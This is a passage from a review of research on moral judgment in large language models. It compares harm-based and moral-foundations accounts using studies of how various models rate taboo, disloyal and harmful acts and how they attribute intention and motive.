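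The results from the three models also aren't independent, because all three come from OpenAI and probably share much of their training text and some of their post-training. Replicating the study with models from other companies would be more informative than adding another GPT model.

### Condemning an act and helping with it

The second study in *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-5 in an agentic mode, where a model carries out tasks as well as answering questions. GPT-5 consistently condemned the taboo acts but often complied with direct requests to help with them. It always refused in a control scenario with an explicitly malicious purpose. The preprint presents this as a gap between moral judgment and action, and as a challenge for developers who want a model to act on its moral judgments.

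The gap bears on the harm account because GPT-5 seems to follow different rules when it judges an act and when it decides whether to help with one. It can condemn an act that has no victim, yet may agree to help with it because no one is harmed. Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and most have little reason to make them refuse merely distasteful ones. So a model could condemn acts on fairly broad moral grounds but refuse requests mostly because of harm.

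The control scenario can't confirm this, because it differs from the taboo requests in intent as well as harm. GPT-5 may refuse because of the stated malice, even if little damage would follow. To separate these explanations, researchers would need one request that is dangerous but well meant and another that is malicious but harmless.

It's also debatable whether condemning an act and then helping with it is a failure. In 1993, 14% of the answers to the harmless stories said that the act was wrong everywhere but that nobody should stop or punish it. Those people were distinguishing between what is wrong and what is other people's business, as many liberal societies encourage them to. Helping goes further than not interfering, and someone who tolerates a neighbor eating the family dog might still refuse to look up a recipe. But a librarian who disapproves of a book will usually fetch it,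 and a developer might reasonably want an assistant to behave similarly when nobody would be hurt.

### Whether models supply the missing victim

No published study seems to have tested dyadic completion in language models directly. A direct test would involve asking a model who, if anyone, is worse off because of a harmless taboo act, or counting the victims it names when explaining its verdict. Ratings of harm are a poor substitute, because a model can rate eating the dog as slightly harmful even if it would name no victim when asked.

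The closest thing to such a test is *The moral reasoning of LLMs*, a conference presentation on GPT-4 (Bonnay and Enguehard, 2024). Bonnay and Enguehard gave the model seven scenarios, including all five of the 1993 stories, and told it to answer as a graduate student taking part in a study. It rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 100 and justified the rating. Its ratings correlated strongly with the share of people who wanted the actor stopped. Bonnay and Enguehard describe GPT-4 as more severe than people, but also warn that the two measures are different, since someone can think an act extremely wrong and still not want anyone to stop it.

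GPT-4 gave the man with the chicken a rating of 95. It wrote that he "does not directly harm another person", but cited a lack of respect for himself, for food safety and for the animal, as well as the risk of disease. When Bonnay and Enguehard objected that the behavior was gross but harmed no one, GPT-4 replied that this was a fair point and lowered its rating to 89, but it brought up food poisoning again.

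The six-point drop is weak evidence that harm hardly mattered. GPT-4 had already granted that no other person was harmed, so the objection added almost no new information. GPT-4's answer suggests that it still counted the risk to the man himself, as did the 37% of adults in 1993 who said he was harming himself, typically because he might get sick. Royzman's students also kept their verdict and went on doubting that the story was harmless, but unlike them, GPT-4 did not run out of reasons. A model can nearly always produce another plausible reason, so the silence that Haidt found so striking in people would be a poor test for a model.

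Bonnay and Enguehard also tested whether the justifications were more than rationalizations. They gave GPT-4 only the justifications, now telling it to answer as a sociologist, and asked it to predict the rating that someone with those reasons would give. The predictions correlated highly with the original ratings. This shows that the justifications are consistent with the ratings, but a good rationalization would be consistent too. A model that gave a rating of 95 because of the taboo and then wrote an explanation severe enough to match would also pass the test.

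A useful next step would be to count the victims in such explanations, provided that researchers compared them with explanations of equally strange but innocent acts. If food poisoning comes up in a model's explanation of any odd act involving a chicken, it has nothing to do with condemnation. Researchers would also have to decide in advance who counts as a victim. The man who might fall ill is clearly a possible victim. But GPT-4's second answer also described the act as disrespectful to nature. A dyadic theorist could score that as harm to a victim, while a moral foundations theorist could score it as simply a statement about purity.

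## How much weight models give to each foundation

The two camps could disagree about whether GPT-4's remarks on the chicken described harm or impurity, but not about how wrong it rated the act. Most research on moral foundations in models relies on such ratings or choices. Researchers measure how much weight a model gives to care, loyalty, purity and so on by comparing how severely it judges violations of each. In the main studies, researchers did not also ask the models how harmful each act was, so the results can't directly test whether judgments reduce to harm, but they do show how severely models judge acts with no obvious victim and how stable those judgments are.

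### Stricter about care, more lenient about loyalty

Kirgis compared his 21 models with the Americans who rated the vignettes for the original 2015 study. For each of the 116 violations, he subtracted the average human rating from each model's rating, then averaged the differences for each company and foundation. A result of 0.5 would mean that a company's models rated violations of that foundation half a point worse, on average, than people did.

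The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less bad. They differed most from people on loyalty, and OpenAI's models gave loyalty violations especially mild ratings. Kirgis calls this pattern a liberal slant, because American liberals also give less weight to loyalty, authority and purity.

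The loyalty result may have a simpler explanation. In many of the loyalty vignettes, someone openly criticizes a group they belong to. For example, a mayor says the neighboring town is much better, and a former general says he would never buy an American product. Kirgis suggests that developers train models to value honesty, which might make the models lenient about candid disloyalty. Vignettes about people who betray their group by lying would test this. The human raters, who were American, may also have minded insults to the United States more than other people would.

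The models Kirgis tested also rated odd but innocent acts, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. Models from most companies gave these acts an average rating of about zero, and only the xAI and Meta models rated them at least as harshly as people did. Most of the models therefore didn't treat oddness alone as wrong, which makes oddness a less likely explanation for their ratings of purity violations. Oddness could still explain those ratings, because keeping an old phone is far less odd than having sex with a chicken.

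### How the models differ from one another

To see where the models disagreed, Kirgis used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of answers varies most. The largest difference was mainly in how severely models judged disloyalty. The second largest was that models that condemned purity violations more tended to condemn unfairness and coercion less. When Kirgis plotted the models and the human average along these two directions, almost every company's larger, more capable models were further from the human average than its smaller, older ones. The larger models gave less weight to loyalty and authority, and more to care, fairness and liberty.

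This trend may not have continued, since the newest models he tested date from the first half of 2025. His appendix describes the analysis as covering 16 sets of answers to 100 questions, which doesn't match the 21 models and 116 vignettes in the main text. More importantly for the harm account, the method removes whatever the models have in common before looking for differences, so it would not reveal whether every model based most of its judgments on harm.

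Kirgis also checked whether models that were strict about one foundation were strict about others. The strongest correlations were among loyalty, authority and purity, as moral foundations theory predicts. The theory also predicts that care and fairness correlate, but they did not correlate strongly. Care instead correlated strongly with purity and authority.

The correlation between care and purity is between models' averages, not between acts, so it doesn't establish that models condemn impure acts because they seem harmful, as a dyadic theorist might conclude. If one company trained its models to be severe about both insults and sexual acts, and another trained its models to be severe about neither, care and purity would correlate across the models even if each model judged the two on separate grounds. Kirgis offers a similar explanation, that all the companies are especially concerned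 to prevent toxic output. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that models do treat purity separately, reporting that it was distinct from the other foundations in the activations of 12 of 14 models.

### Six chatbots and an early GPT-3

In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) gave 90 of the vignettes to GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V3, five times each. Unfairness got the highest average rating (2.86) and disloyalty the lowest (1.50), although they mistakenly name liberty as the lowest in their discussion section. All six chatbots rated violations of the individualizing foundations worse than violations of the binding ones, by margins ranging from 0.53 points for Grok 3 to 0.93 for Claude 3.

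People show a similar margin, about 0.4 points in the original American sample, according to averages reproduced in *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). So Grok 3's margin was fairly close to the average American's, while Claude's was about twice as large.

The chatbots varied in how severely they judged purity and care violations. DeepSeek's average for purity violations was 2.92, slightly above the human average of 2.81, and Mistral rated them about as severely as unfairness. GPT-4 and Gemini were less strict than people about care, averaging 2.52 and 2.31 against the human average of 2.79. The pattern Kirgis found on average therefore doesn't hold for every model and every way of asking.

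Some early models had a different profile. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to Google's PaLM and several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. One GPT-3 version, DaVinci2, gave the most weight to fairness and harm and the least to authority, but its five scores were fairly close together, with loyalty and purity weighted almost as much as harm. As a result, the human group it most resembled was conservatives who had answered the questionnaire online.

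The next version, DaVinci3, was less like those conservatives and closest to politically moderate Koreans. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training with human feedback caused the change, which would fit the more liberal profile of later chatbots. But they compared finished models, which may have differed in other ways.

The researchers also tried to raise DaVinci2's scores one foundation at a time by adding a sentence to the prompt. They found no sentence that increased the weight on fairness without also increasing the weight on harm. A dyadic theorist might take this as a hint that the model treats unfairness as a kind of harm, but the method was crude. The sentence that raised purity the most was "You believe that some people are more important than others", which has more to do with rank than with contamination.

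### Choosing the worse of two acts

An average rating for each foundation is only meaningful if the model ranks wrongs in a reasonably stable order. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They give the example of a military system choosing among three targets. Striking A would make civilians watch enemy soldiers die, striking B would destroy an ally's tank, and striking C would destroy a religious site. Suppose the system judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. It could give a plausible reason for each choice, but no scale of wrongness could produce all three, because A would have to be worse than itself.

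A model's choices are transitive if, whenever it judges x worse than y and y worse than z, it also judges x worse than z. A model that judged only by perceived harm would choose transitively, apart from errors, because it would rank every act on one scale. So would a model that added up separate scores for harm, disloyalty and impurity. Transitive choices therefore don't favor either theory. Intransitive choices would count against both of these simple theories, though a model that judged by several criteria could make them more easily, by comparing one pair of acts on harm and the next on impurity.

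Wasson and colleagues divided care into physical and emotional harm, which gave them seven kinds of violation and 21 possible pairs. For each pair, they asked the models which act was morally worse and recorded the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They grouped the vignettes into six blocks, from the most severe to the mildest, and presented every pair in both orders, so each model made 12 sets of 21 choices. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, none of which reasoned at length before answering.

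A set of choices fits a ranking if the model gives the higher-ranked act a probability of at least 50% in every pair. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking. Random choices would do so in only about 1 of every 400 sets, so the models were much more consistent than chance. But only eight sets still fitted when the researchers raised the threshold to 90%, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. The researchers also tested whether a model might be switching between several rankings, and only 13 sets were consistent with that.

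In the 36 rankings, physical harm came first or second 28 times, and authority and loyalty took the bottom two places 20 times. Purity's position varied the most, and it sometimes came first or last.

The order of presentation affected the results far more than it should. Each of the five models received six blocks in both orders, and in 26 of these 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or the loops that prevented a ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders for three of its six blocks.

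Grok's fourth block is an extreme case. In the original order, it ranked running over a squirrel on purpose as the worst of seven acts and canceling a blind date after seeing the woman as sixth. With the order reversed, the blind date came first and the squirrel sixth, and 18 of the 21 choices flipped. In those 18 pairs, Grok picked the same number both times, although that number now labeled the other act, so these answers are very weak evidence of how much weight it gives each foundation.

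### Why purity moves around

GPT-5.2's rankings suggest one reason for purity's inconsistent position. It judged sex with a dead loved one to be the worst act in its block in both orders, ahead of a woman throwing her cat across the room. It put eating pizza off a corpse second, and the man with the frozen chicken first or second. But a drunk elderly man who offers oral sex to anyone in a bar came fifth or sixth, and a gay man who offers sex in return for a drink came sixth or last. People rated the drunk man's offer the worst of the six purity violations. GPT-5.2 seems to have been lenient about sexual offers that other adults could refuse and severe about corpses and the chicken, a difference that a single weight for purity would not show.

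Purity ratings were also, on average, the most stable when Oliver and colleagues repeated their questions. Their measure of stability tends to be high when the acts within a foundation get very different ratings, so this result is compatible with the inconsistent rankings. It also fits the idea that models distinguish sharply between purity violations.

A dyadic theorist could explain some of GPT-5.2's choices by saying that it treats the dead as victims who can't consent. The chicken case is harder to explain, because GPT-5.2 judged the man with the chicken to be worse than a girl who laughs when she realizes that her friend's father is the janitor, and only the girl's laughter has an obvious victim. It made the same choice whichever case came first. But GPT-5.2 may have counted the risk of food poisoning as a harm, as GPT-4 did.

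### How averaging can create a hierarchy

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of choices, four of the five models now fitted a single ranking, and all four put physical harm first and loyalty last. Averaging itself can make results look much tidier.

| Probability of judging | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| B worse than C | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
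| A worse than C | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

In the first set, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. The second set contains a loop in the opposite direction. Neither set fits any ranking, but averaging them produces one, with A worst and C least bad.

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the shared hierarchy is an artifact and that the averaged rankings match none of the individual ones. The second claim is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to the one it produced in both orders for the fourth block. Averaging over the two orders is a reasonable way to cancel a bias toward one position, but averaging over blocks is harder to defend because each block contains different acts.

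The violations in a block were not equally severe, which is another problem with treating the averaged ranking as a set of moral weights. People rated the physical harms as worse than the disloyal acts in all six blocks. The table compares the average human rating of each kind of vignette with its place in the models' averaged rankings, where 1 is the worst.

| Kind of violation | Human rating (0 to 4) | GPT-5.2 and Gemini | DeepSeek | Grok |
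|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 3.15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Purity | 3.13 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Emotional harm | 3.00 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Fairness | 2.97 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Liberty | 2.65 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Authority | 2.50 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Loyalty | 2.10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini put the violations in the same order as people did, except that liberty and emotional harm swapped places. Physical harm may have come first simply because people also rate those particular acts as the worst. Five of the six physical harm acts involved cruelty to animals.

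More surprisingly, all four models rank emotional harm low, below purity. If they simply gave harm the most weight, hurting someone's feelings should also rank near the top. This is evidence against the common summary that harm matters most in models' moral judgments, though dyadic theorists could answer that the models rate a rude remark as only slightly harmful.

### Weight and the reason for a judgment

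All these studies are limited because the same result can have several explanations. Claude's average rating for disloyalty in Oliver and colleagues' study was only 1.19. Claude may judge by harm alone and see little harm in a coach who celebrates with the opposing team. It may treat disloyalty as a separate but minor wrong. Or it may give some weight to loyalty and more to honesty.

The same is true of high ratings. DeepSeek's 2.92 for purity violations could mean that it treats purity as a concern in its own right, or that it treats eating a dead pet as quite harmful. So rating harmful acts as the worst, or impure acts well above zero, doesn't show whether a model judges disloyal and impure acts by their harm or by something else. Kirgis could have begun to distinguish these explanations by adding one question per vignette about how harmful the act was.

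### When models relabel violations as care or fairness

Some researchers have asked models what kind of moral wrong a behavior is, which is somewhat closer to asking for a reason. Yan and colleagues turned the vignettes into 1,160 illustrated scenes, with a speech bubble for the main character. In one task, a model had to say which of the six foundations the character violated, or that the behavior was not morally wrong. In a revised version of the study, GPT-5 gave the intended answer 68% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 74%, compared with 14% for random guessing.

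In results averaged over more than 20 models, the models often misclassified violations of loyalty, authority and purity as acceptable or as outside morality. When they did classify a violation as wrong, they often labeled it a violation of care or fairness instead. Yan and colleagues blame training data that overemphasizes harm and individual rights.

Dyadic theory can explain both kinds of mistake. A model that judged by harm would classify an impure act as acceptable if it identified no victim, and as a violation of care if it identified one. But a model that gave purity little weight would also classify many impure acts as acceptable, and dyadic theory doesn't specifically predict the label "fairness". Most of the models were fairly small open models, and some tended to choose an option because of its position. The comparison with humans is also unusually demanding, because the vignettes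 were chosen for high agreement among human raters.

Oliver and colleagues found something similar in one-sentence justifications from six chatbots. Software sorted the sentences by foundation, using word lists and a statistical classifier. The label matched the intended foundation for about 82% of the care and fairness vignettes, but only 46% for loyalty and 32% for purity. The paper also reports 93% for purity, but the procedure behind that figure used the intended answers to decide which labels to keep. The lower figures are more informative, though they don't show that the chatbots were talking about harm, because a justification that called an act "deeply inappropriate" would also count as a mismatch.

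More recently, Skórski and Landowska (2025) found in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* that models labeling ordinary text often miss moral content altogether, so a missed purity violation need not reflect a particular weakness on purity. People also find loyalty, authority and purity harder to identify than care and fairness. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that annotators agreed less about those three foundations, and that software that took account of each annotator's own views improved most on them.

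Models don't always shift labels toward harm either. *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025) reports that human annotators accepted about 93% of the models' foundation labels for social media posts about vaccination, though they may have been inclined to accept a label they had already been shown. In one case, a model labeled a post that mentioned turkeys and Christmas as purity. One annotator agreed, another chose care, and a third saw no moral content.

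A model may also mention a concern such as loyalty when predicting what people do, but give it little weight in its own moral judgments. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered questions about a witness deciding whether to report a crime. The culprit ranged from a stranger to a family member. The models answered yes more than 90% of the time on average when asked whether reporting was right or whether they would do it themselves. They answered yes only about half the time when asked whether people actually report such crimes, and they mentioned loyalty much more often, especially when the culprit was close to the witness.

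Loyalty had little influence on these models' own decisions, but they could evidently use the idea to predict what people do, so the low weight they gave it is not a sign that they lack the concept. Across all the questions, words about care were the most prominent in their explanations, and words about purity were so rare that the researchers left them out of the analysis. But the crimes were assault, burglary and fraud, which all have obvious victims and little to do with purity.

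## Whether models respond to harm, intention and vulnerability

Researchers can learn more about which features of an act affect a model's rating by changing those features one at a time. On the harm account, an act should seem less wrong if it does less damage, if the agent didn't intend the damage, or if the patient can't suffer. Researchers have studied all three factors in language models, but rarely to test dyadic theory, and much of the work used models that are now old.

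### Rated harm and condemnation

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, mainly studied how induced emotions affect models' decisions, but in one experiment they asked about harm and wrongness separately. The vignettes covered harm, fairness and purity, and included a version of the dog story. The model rated its agreement with five statements about each vignette on a scale from 1 to 5, one statement per prompt. Tak and colleagues averaged the wrongness and punishment ratings into a condemnation score, and the harm and negative consequences ratings into a harm score.

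Vignettes with higher harm scores also had higher condemnation scores in the open models Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B. The link was usually clearest among the most harmful vignettes.

Dyadic theory predicts this, but it doesn't show that judgments depend on harm alone, since the link was also strong for the made-up judge who added a point for every purity violation. Tak and colleagues also calculated their correlation across all three kinds of vignette together, so cruel acts that score high on both scales and minor cheating that scores low on both could produce a strong overall correlation, even if harm didn't predict judgments of the purity violations. The correlation within the purity vignettes would be more informative.

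Tak and colleagues also induced disgust, either through the prompt or by adding a vector to the model's activations. Disgust increased condemnation and left the link between condemnation and harm largely intact. Disgust may have made the models condemn acts more without making the acts seem more harmful, which would mean that something besides harm affected the verdict. Or the models may have condemned the acts more because disgust led them to rate the acts as more harmful. The planned tests of disgust covered condemnation but not harm, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

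### Why agreement with people says little

In 2023, Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and two co-authors compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's and found a correlation of 0.95. Even if people judge by perceived harm, this close agreement does not by itself show that the model does too.

Models' moral ratings can correlate highly with people's and still differ from them. In a later study, described in Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), a team led by Matthew Grizzard compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people on 60 situations. The correlations were high again, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. One model used nine different scores for all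 60 situations and the other used 16, while people's average ratings took 57 different values, so the models gave the same score to many acts that people consider quite different.

A correlation can also be high just because the scenarios include both good deeds and bad ones. Schröder and colleagues had people and models rate 30 of Dillion's scenarios, 16 good deeds and 14 bad ones, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The ratings from a mini version of GPT-4 correlated with people's at 0.99. But judging by the averages in the paper, a rater who gave 4 to every good deed and −4 to every bad one would also reach 0.99. Among the 14 bad deeds alone, the correlation between the model and people is a little under 0.6. The 0.99 therefore shows mainly that the model could distinguish good deeds, such as helping a neighbor, from bad ones, such as shaking a baby, which almost any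 theory of moral judgment would predict.

### Taking away the victim

Schröder and colleagues then changed a few words in each scenario to greatly alter its meaning. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios. Several of the changes happen to remove one part of the harm template.

| Original act | Reworded act | What changes | People's rating | GPT-4 mini's rating |
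|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking a crying baby, causing brain damage | Shaking a crying baby doll, causing damage | Patient | −3.5 to −1.6 | −4.0 to −3.5 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbor | Closing it on an elderly mosquito | Patient | −2.4 to 1.2 | −3.5 to −3.3 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Setting traps to kill rats | Patient | −2.8 to 1.2 | −4.0 to −1.6 |
| Lashing a pony with a whip | Lashing it with a blade of grass | Damage | −2.0 to −1.1 | −3.6 to −3.6 |
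| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | Cutting it off to shave him | Intention | −2.9 to 0.5 | −3.9 to −3.8 |
| Eating pizza off a dead body | Removing pizza from a dead body | Defilement | −2.8 to −0.4 | −4.0 to −2.5 |

Across all 30 scenarios, the rewording changed people's average rating by 2.20 points. It changed GPT-4 mini's by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama 3.1's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments. On the reworded scenarios, the correlations between the models' ratings and people's fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

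A doll can't suffer, so a model that condemned the shaking because of the baby's suffering should have become much more lenient when a doll replaced the baby, but GPT-4 mini hardly did. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models responded to similar wording rather than to meaning. That seems too sweeping, because GPT-4 mini's rating rose by 2.4 points when rats replaced the cats and by 1.5 when the man removed the pizza instead of eating it. But in many of the other cases, the model apparently condemned an act because it looked like a familiar wrong, whether or not it still had a victim.

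This is a problem for both theories of moral judgment as accounts of these models. A rating that stays the same when the victim disappears isn't tracking harm, and nothing suggests that it is tracking loyalty or purity instead. The ratings may have stayed the same partly because the sentences were so odd. The model may have treated "shave" as a misprint for "shame", although the prompt explained that surprising words were not errors. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones might well respond to details such as the mosquito. The experiment would be easy to repeat with stronger models, preferably using unpublished scenarios.

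### Harm as a means and as a side effect

The early evidence on how models treat intention comes from *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which collected 206 stories, including 62 moral dilemmas, from 24 cognitive science papers. In one dilemma, a demolition expert sees a teenager about to accidentally set off an explosive charge, which would bring the building down on both of them and a crowd of spectators. The expert can prevent this only by dropping a cinder block on the teenager's head, which will kill him. Of the people asked, 72% said this was permissible.

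The researchers labeled each dilemma for features that earlier experiments had found to affect people's judgments. One was whether the harm was a means to the goal, as in this story, or only a side effect. For each feature, they took the average probability that a model would answer "permissible" when the feature was present and subtracted the average when it was absent. People generally find harm more acceptable as a side effect, but no model showed a clear preference either way. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1 were much more willing than the other models to accept a harm that would have happened anyway. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared people's reluctance to approve of harm that involves personal force, such as pushing someone.

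Misreading doesn't seem to explain all of this. Nie and colleagues checked GPT-4's explanations for ten moral dilemmas where it disagreed with people, and none got the facts of the story wrong. However, the 62 dilemmas differ in five features at once, so few pairs are closely matched. The lack of a clear preference is therefore weak evidence that the models ignored the difference between means and side effects.

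Researchers have also tested models for the Knobe effect, using the story of an executive whose program affects the environment. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) gave the story to four models 100 times each, half with the harmful outcome and half with the helpful one. 82% of people call the harm intentional, and 23% call the help intentional. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro, the figures were 100% and 0%. Llama 2 showed a smaller difference.

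Such unanimity is typical of the "correct answer" effect, in which a model answers a debatable question as if it had one right answer. The story is among the most famous in experimental philosophy, so the models may have learned the expected result. Like the human participants, the models also answered a question about blame or praise just before the one about intention, which could have made their answers more consistent.

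*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions on a larger set of 80 scenarios. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused the deaths. The side effect was bad in half the scenarios and good in the other half. In the base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, the ratings for good and bad side effects largely overlapped. All three post-trained versions rated the bad side effects as more intentional than the good ones, and Gemma did so most strongly.

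The asymmetry may therefore come mostly from post-training. But base models are worse at following instructions to answer on a scale, so their ratings may have been too noisy to show an asymmetry that was already there.

Raimondi and colleagues then tried to locate the effect. They ran the same scenario through the base and post-trained versions of a model, replaced the post-trained version's activations at one layer with the base version's, and let the post-trained version finish the computation. Doing this at a single critical layer removed the asymmetry. They conclude that the bias is confined to particular layers. But the activations at one layer carry the results of all the layers before it, so replacing them also discards whatever the post-trained version had computed earlier. The experiment therefore shows only that the later layers don't produce the asymmetry by themselves.

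The Knobe effect shows that the harmfulness of an outcome affects how intentional the act seems, as the dyadic loop predicts. The harm account also needs evidence that judging an act more intentional makes a model condemn it more, which the Knobe effect doesn't provide. Varshney mentions that people judge a failed murder more severely than an accidental killing. Researchers could test for this second link by giving models both cases, along with a successful murder and a harmless accident, and measuring how much intention and damage each contribute to the verdict. None of the experiments described here does this.

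### The motives models assume

People often have to guess an agent's intentions, and recent work suggests that models guess differently than people do. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services the colleague never provided. The physician either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or the press. Two samples totalling 867 people had already rated the physician's character and motives, which included duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague. Wu and Dreher put the same questions to GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 8B.

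The models mostly ranked the physician's character across the four versions as people did, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.95 in one of the two comparisons. But they rated his motives differently. People rated a physician who reported as no more concerned for others than one who kept quiet, while every model rated him as more concerned, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale. When he reported, people's ratings of his wish to harm the colleague rose by 0.66 points, while changes in the models' ratings ranged from a fall of 0.38 to a rise of 0.49.

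The wish to harm is the motive closest to the harm template. People who saw more of it in the physician judged the physician's character more harshly, but this relationship was also significantly weaker in four of the five models, perhaps partly because the models' ratings varied so little.

A model might also recognize the hostile motive but avoid mentioning it, because post-training discourages attributing malice to someone who exposes fraud. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tested this in Gemma 4 12B. They wrote short texts that stated a person's motive outright and used them to find a concept direction for each motive in the model's activations. They measured how far the activations lay along each motive's direction just before the model gave its rating. To compare this measurement with the rating, they put both on one scale, where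 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 the level for texts that state its opposite.

The two measurements of the wish to harm were close. When the physician reported to the hospital, it was 0.10 in Gemma's activations and −0.02 in its rating. This difference was well within the margin of error, so there was no sign that the rating left out a suspicion of malice. Duty was 0.69 in the activations but 1.18 in the rating, which suggests that the rating overstated the physician's virtue. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also rated the wish to harm lower than people did, though Wu and Shi could not examine their activations.

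Gemma did respond to hostility once the story gave a reason for it. A sentence that gave the physician cause for resentment raised both measurements of his wish to harm, by 0.24 in the activations and 0.20 in the rating. In a parallel story about an insurance employee, Gemma completed a sentence about why he had acted as he did. At most 1% of its completions mentioned a wish to harm his colleagues, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers. After Wu and Shi added a sentence about a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. An unrelated sentence about moving an armchair had little effect.

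These results make the rewording experiment look less damaging for newer models, since one added sentence changed Gemma's answers in a sensible direction. They also indicate that Gemma reads less malice into an ambiguous act than people do. A model that judges by harm may therefore reach milder verdicts than people do when the intention is unclear, even with the same template. Wu and Shi then shifted Gemma's activations along the direction for a hostile or selfish motive, which raised its ratings of both motives to the human level. A next step would be to repeat this shift and see whether Gemma judges the physician's character more harshly, which would test whether perceived intention affects the verdict.

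### When the agent is a machine

*Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the agent's role by keeping the damage the same and changing who caused it. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 with a new story in which a supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid another car, goes out of control and kills a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The driver was either a person or an automated system. The table gives average blame on a scale from 1 to 10.

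| Who judged | Human driver | Machine driver |
|---|---|---|
| 259 people in China | 5.24 | 6.73 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 |

GPT-4's gap was about twice as large as people's. The standardized effect was about five times as large (3.05 standard deviations against 0.59), but mostly because GPT-4's answers varied so little from one conversation to the next. The comparison also isn't quite equal, because the question about the machine combined blame for the driving system and its manufacturer, so some of the extra blame may have been for the company.

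In another study, Chu and colleagues asked only about the driverless car. The models judged four accidents that began with bad luck, such as a falling tree, on scales from 0 to 1. GPT-4 rated the car's action 0.08 more harmful and 0.08 less morally right than a human driver's identical action. But it rated the car's action 0.08 less intentional, whereas Americans in an earlier study had rated machines' actions as more intentional. In its explanations, GPT-4 typically wrote that cars follow programmed algorithms and have no intentions.

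So GPT-4 judged more harshly the driver whose accident it rated as more harmful, even though it rated that driver's intention lower. In Varshney's formula, which multiplies perceived harm by perceived intention, less intention should have offset at least some of the extra harm. Perceived harm may have mattered more, or GPT-4 may have applied a higher standard of driving to machines and therefore rated their accidents as more harmful. Each conversation included all the questions, so the answers could also have influenced one another. The damage was the same for both drivers, so it can't explain the difference in judgment.

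### A patient who is partly to blame

A victim may also have helped to cause the harm. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) describes two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behavior, while Patient B drank heavily, smoked or took drugs, which may have contributed to the illness. The researchers tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and compared them with people in an earlier study.

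People and models agreed almost exactly on how responsible B was for the behavior, with averages of 4.42 out of 5 for people and 4.43 for models. But given a choice between A, B and a random draw, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to A, while models did so in only 9.4% of responses with extended reasoning and 24.7% without it. Most models nearly always chose the random draw, though some did not. Llama 4 Scout, for example, almost always chose A. Models also agreed more strongly than people that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's behavior (5.6 against 3.9 out of 7).

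Both patients need the kidney equally, so a model that considered only harm would have no reason to prefer either and might well choose at random. But models that reasoned at length usually acknowledged B's responsibility and then set it aside, citing fairness or equal treatment. If those explanations are accurate, the models were applying a principle about how to divide a scarce resource, which would count as fairness in moral foundations theory. Dyadic theorists could reply that unfair treatment is itself a harm to B. Choosing at random is consistent with both accounts, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

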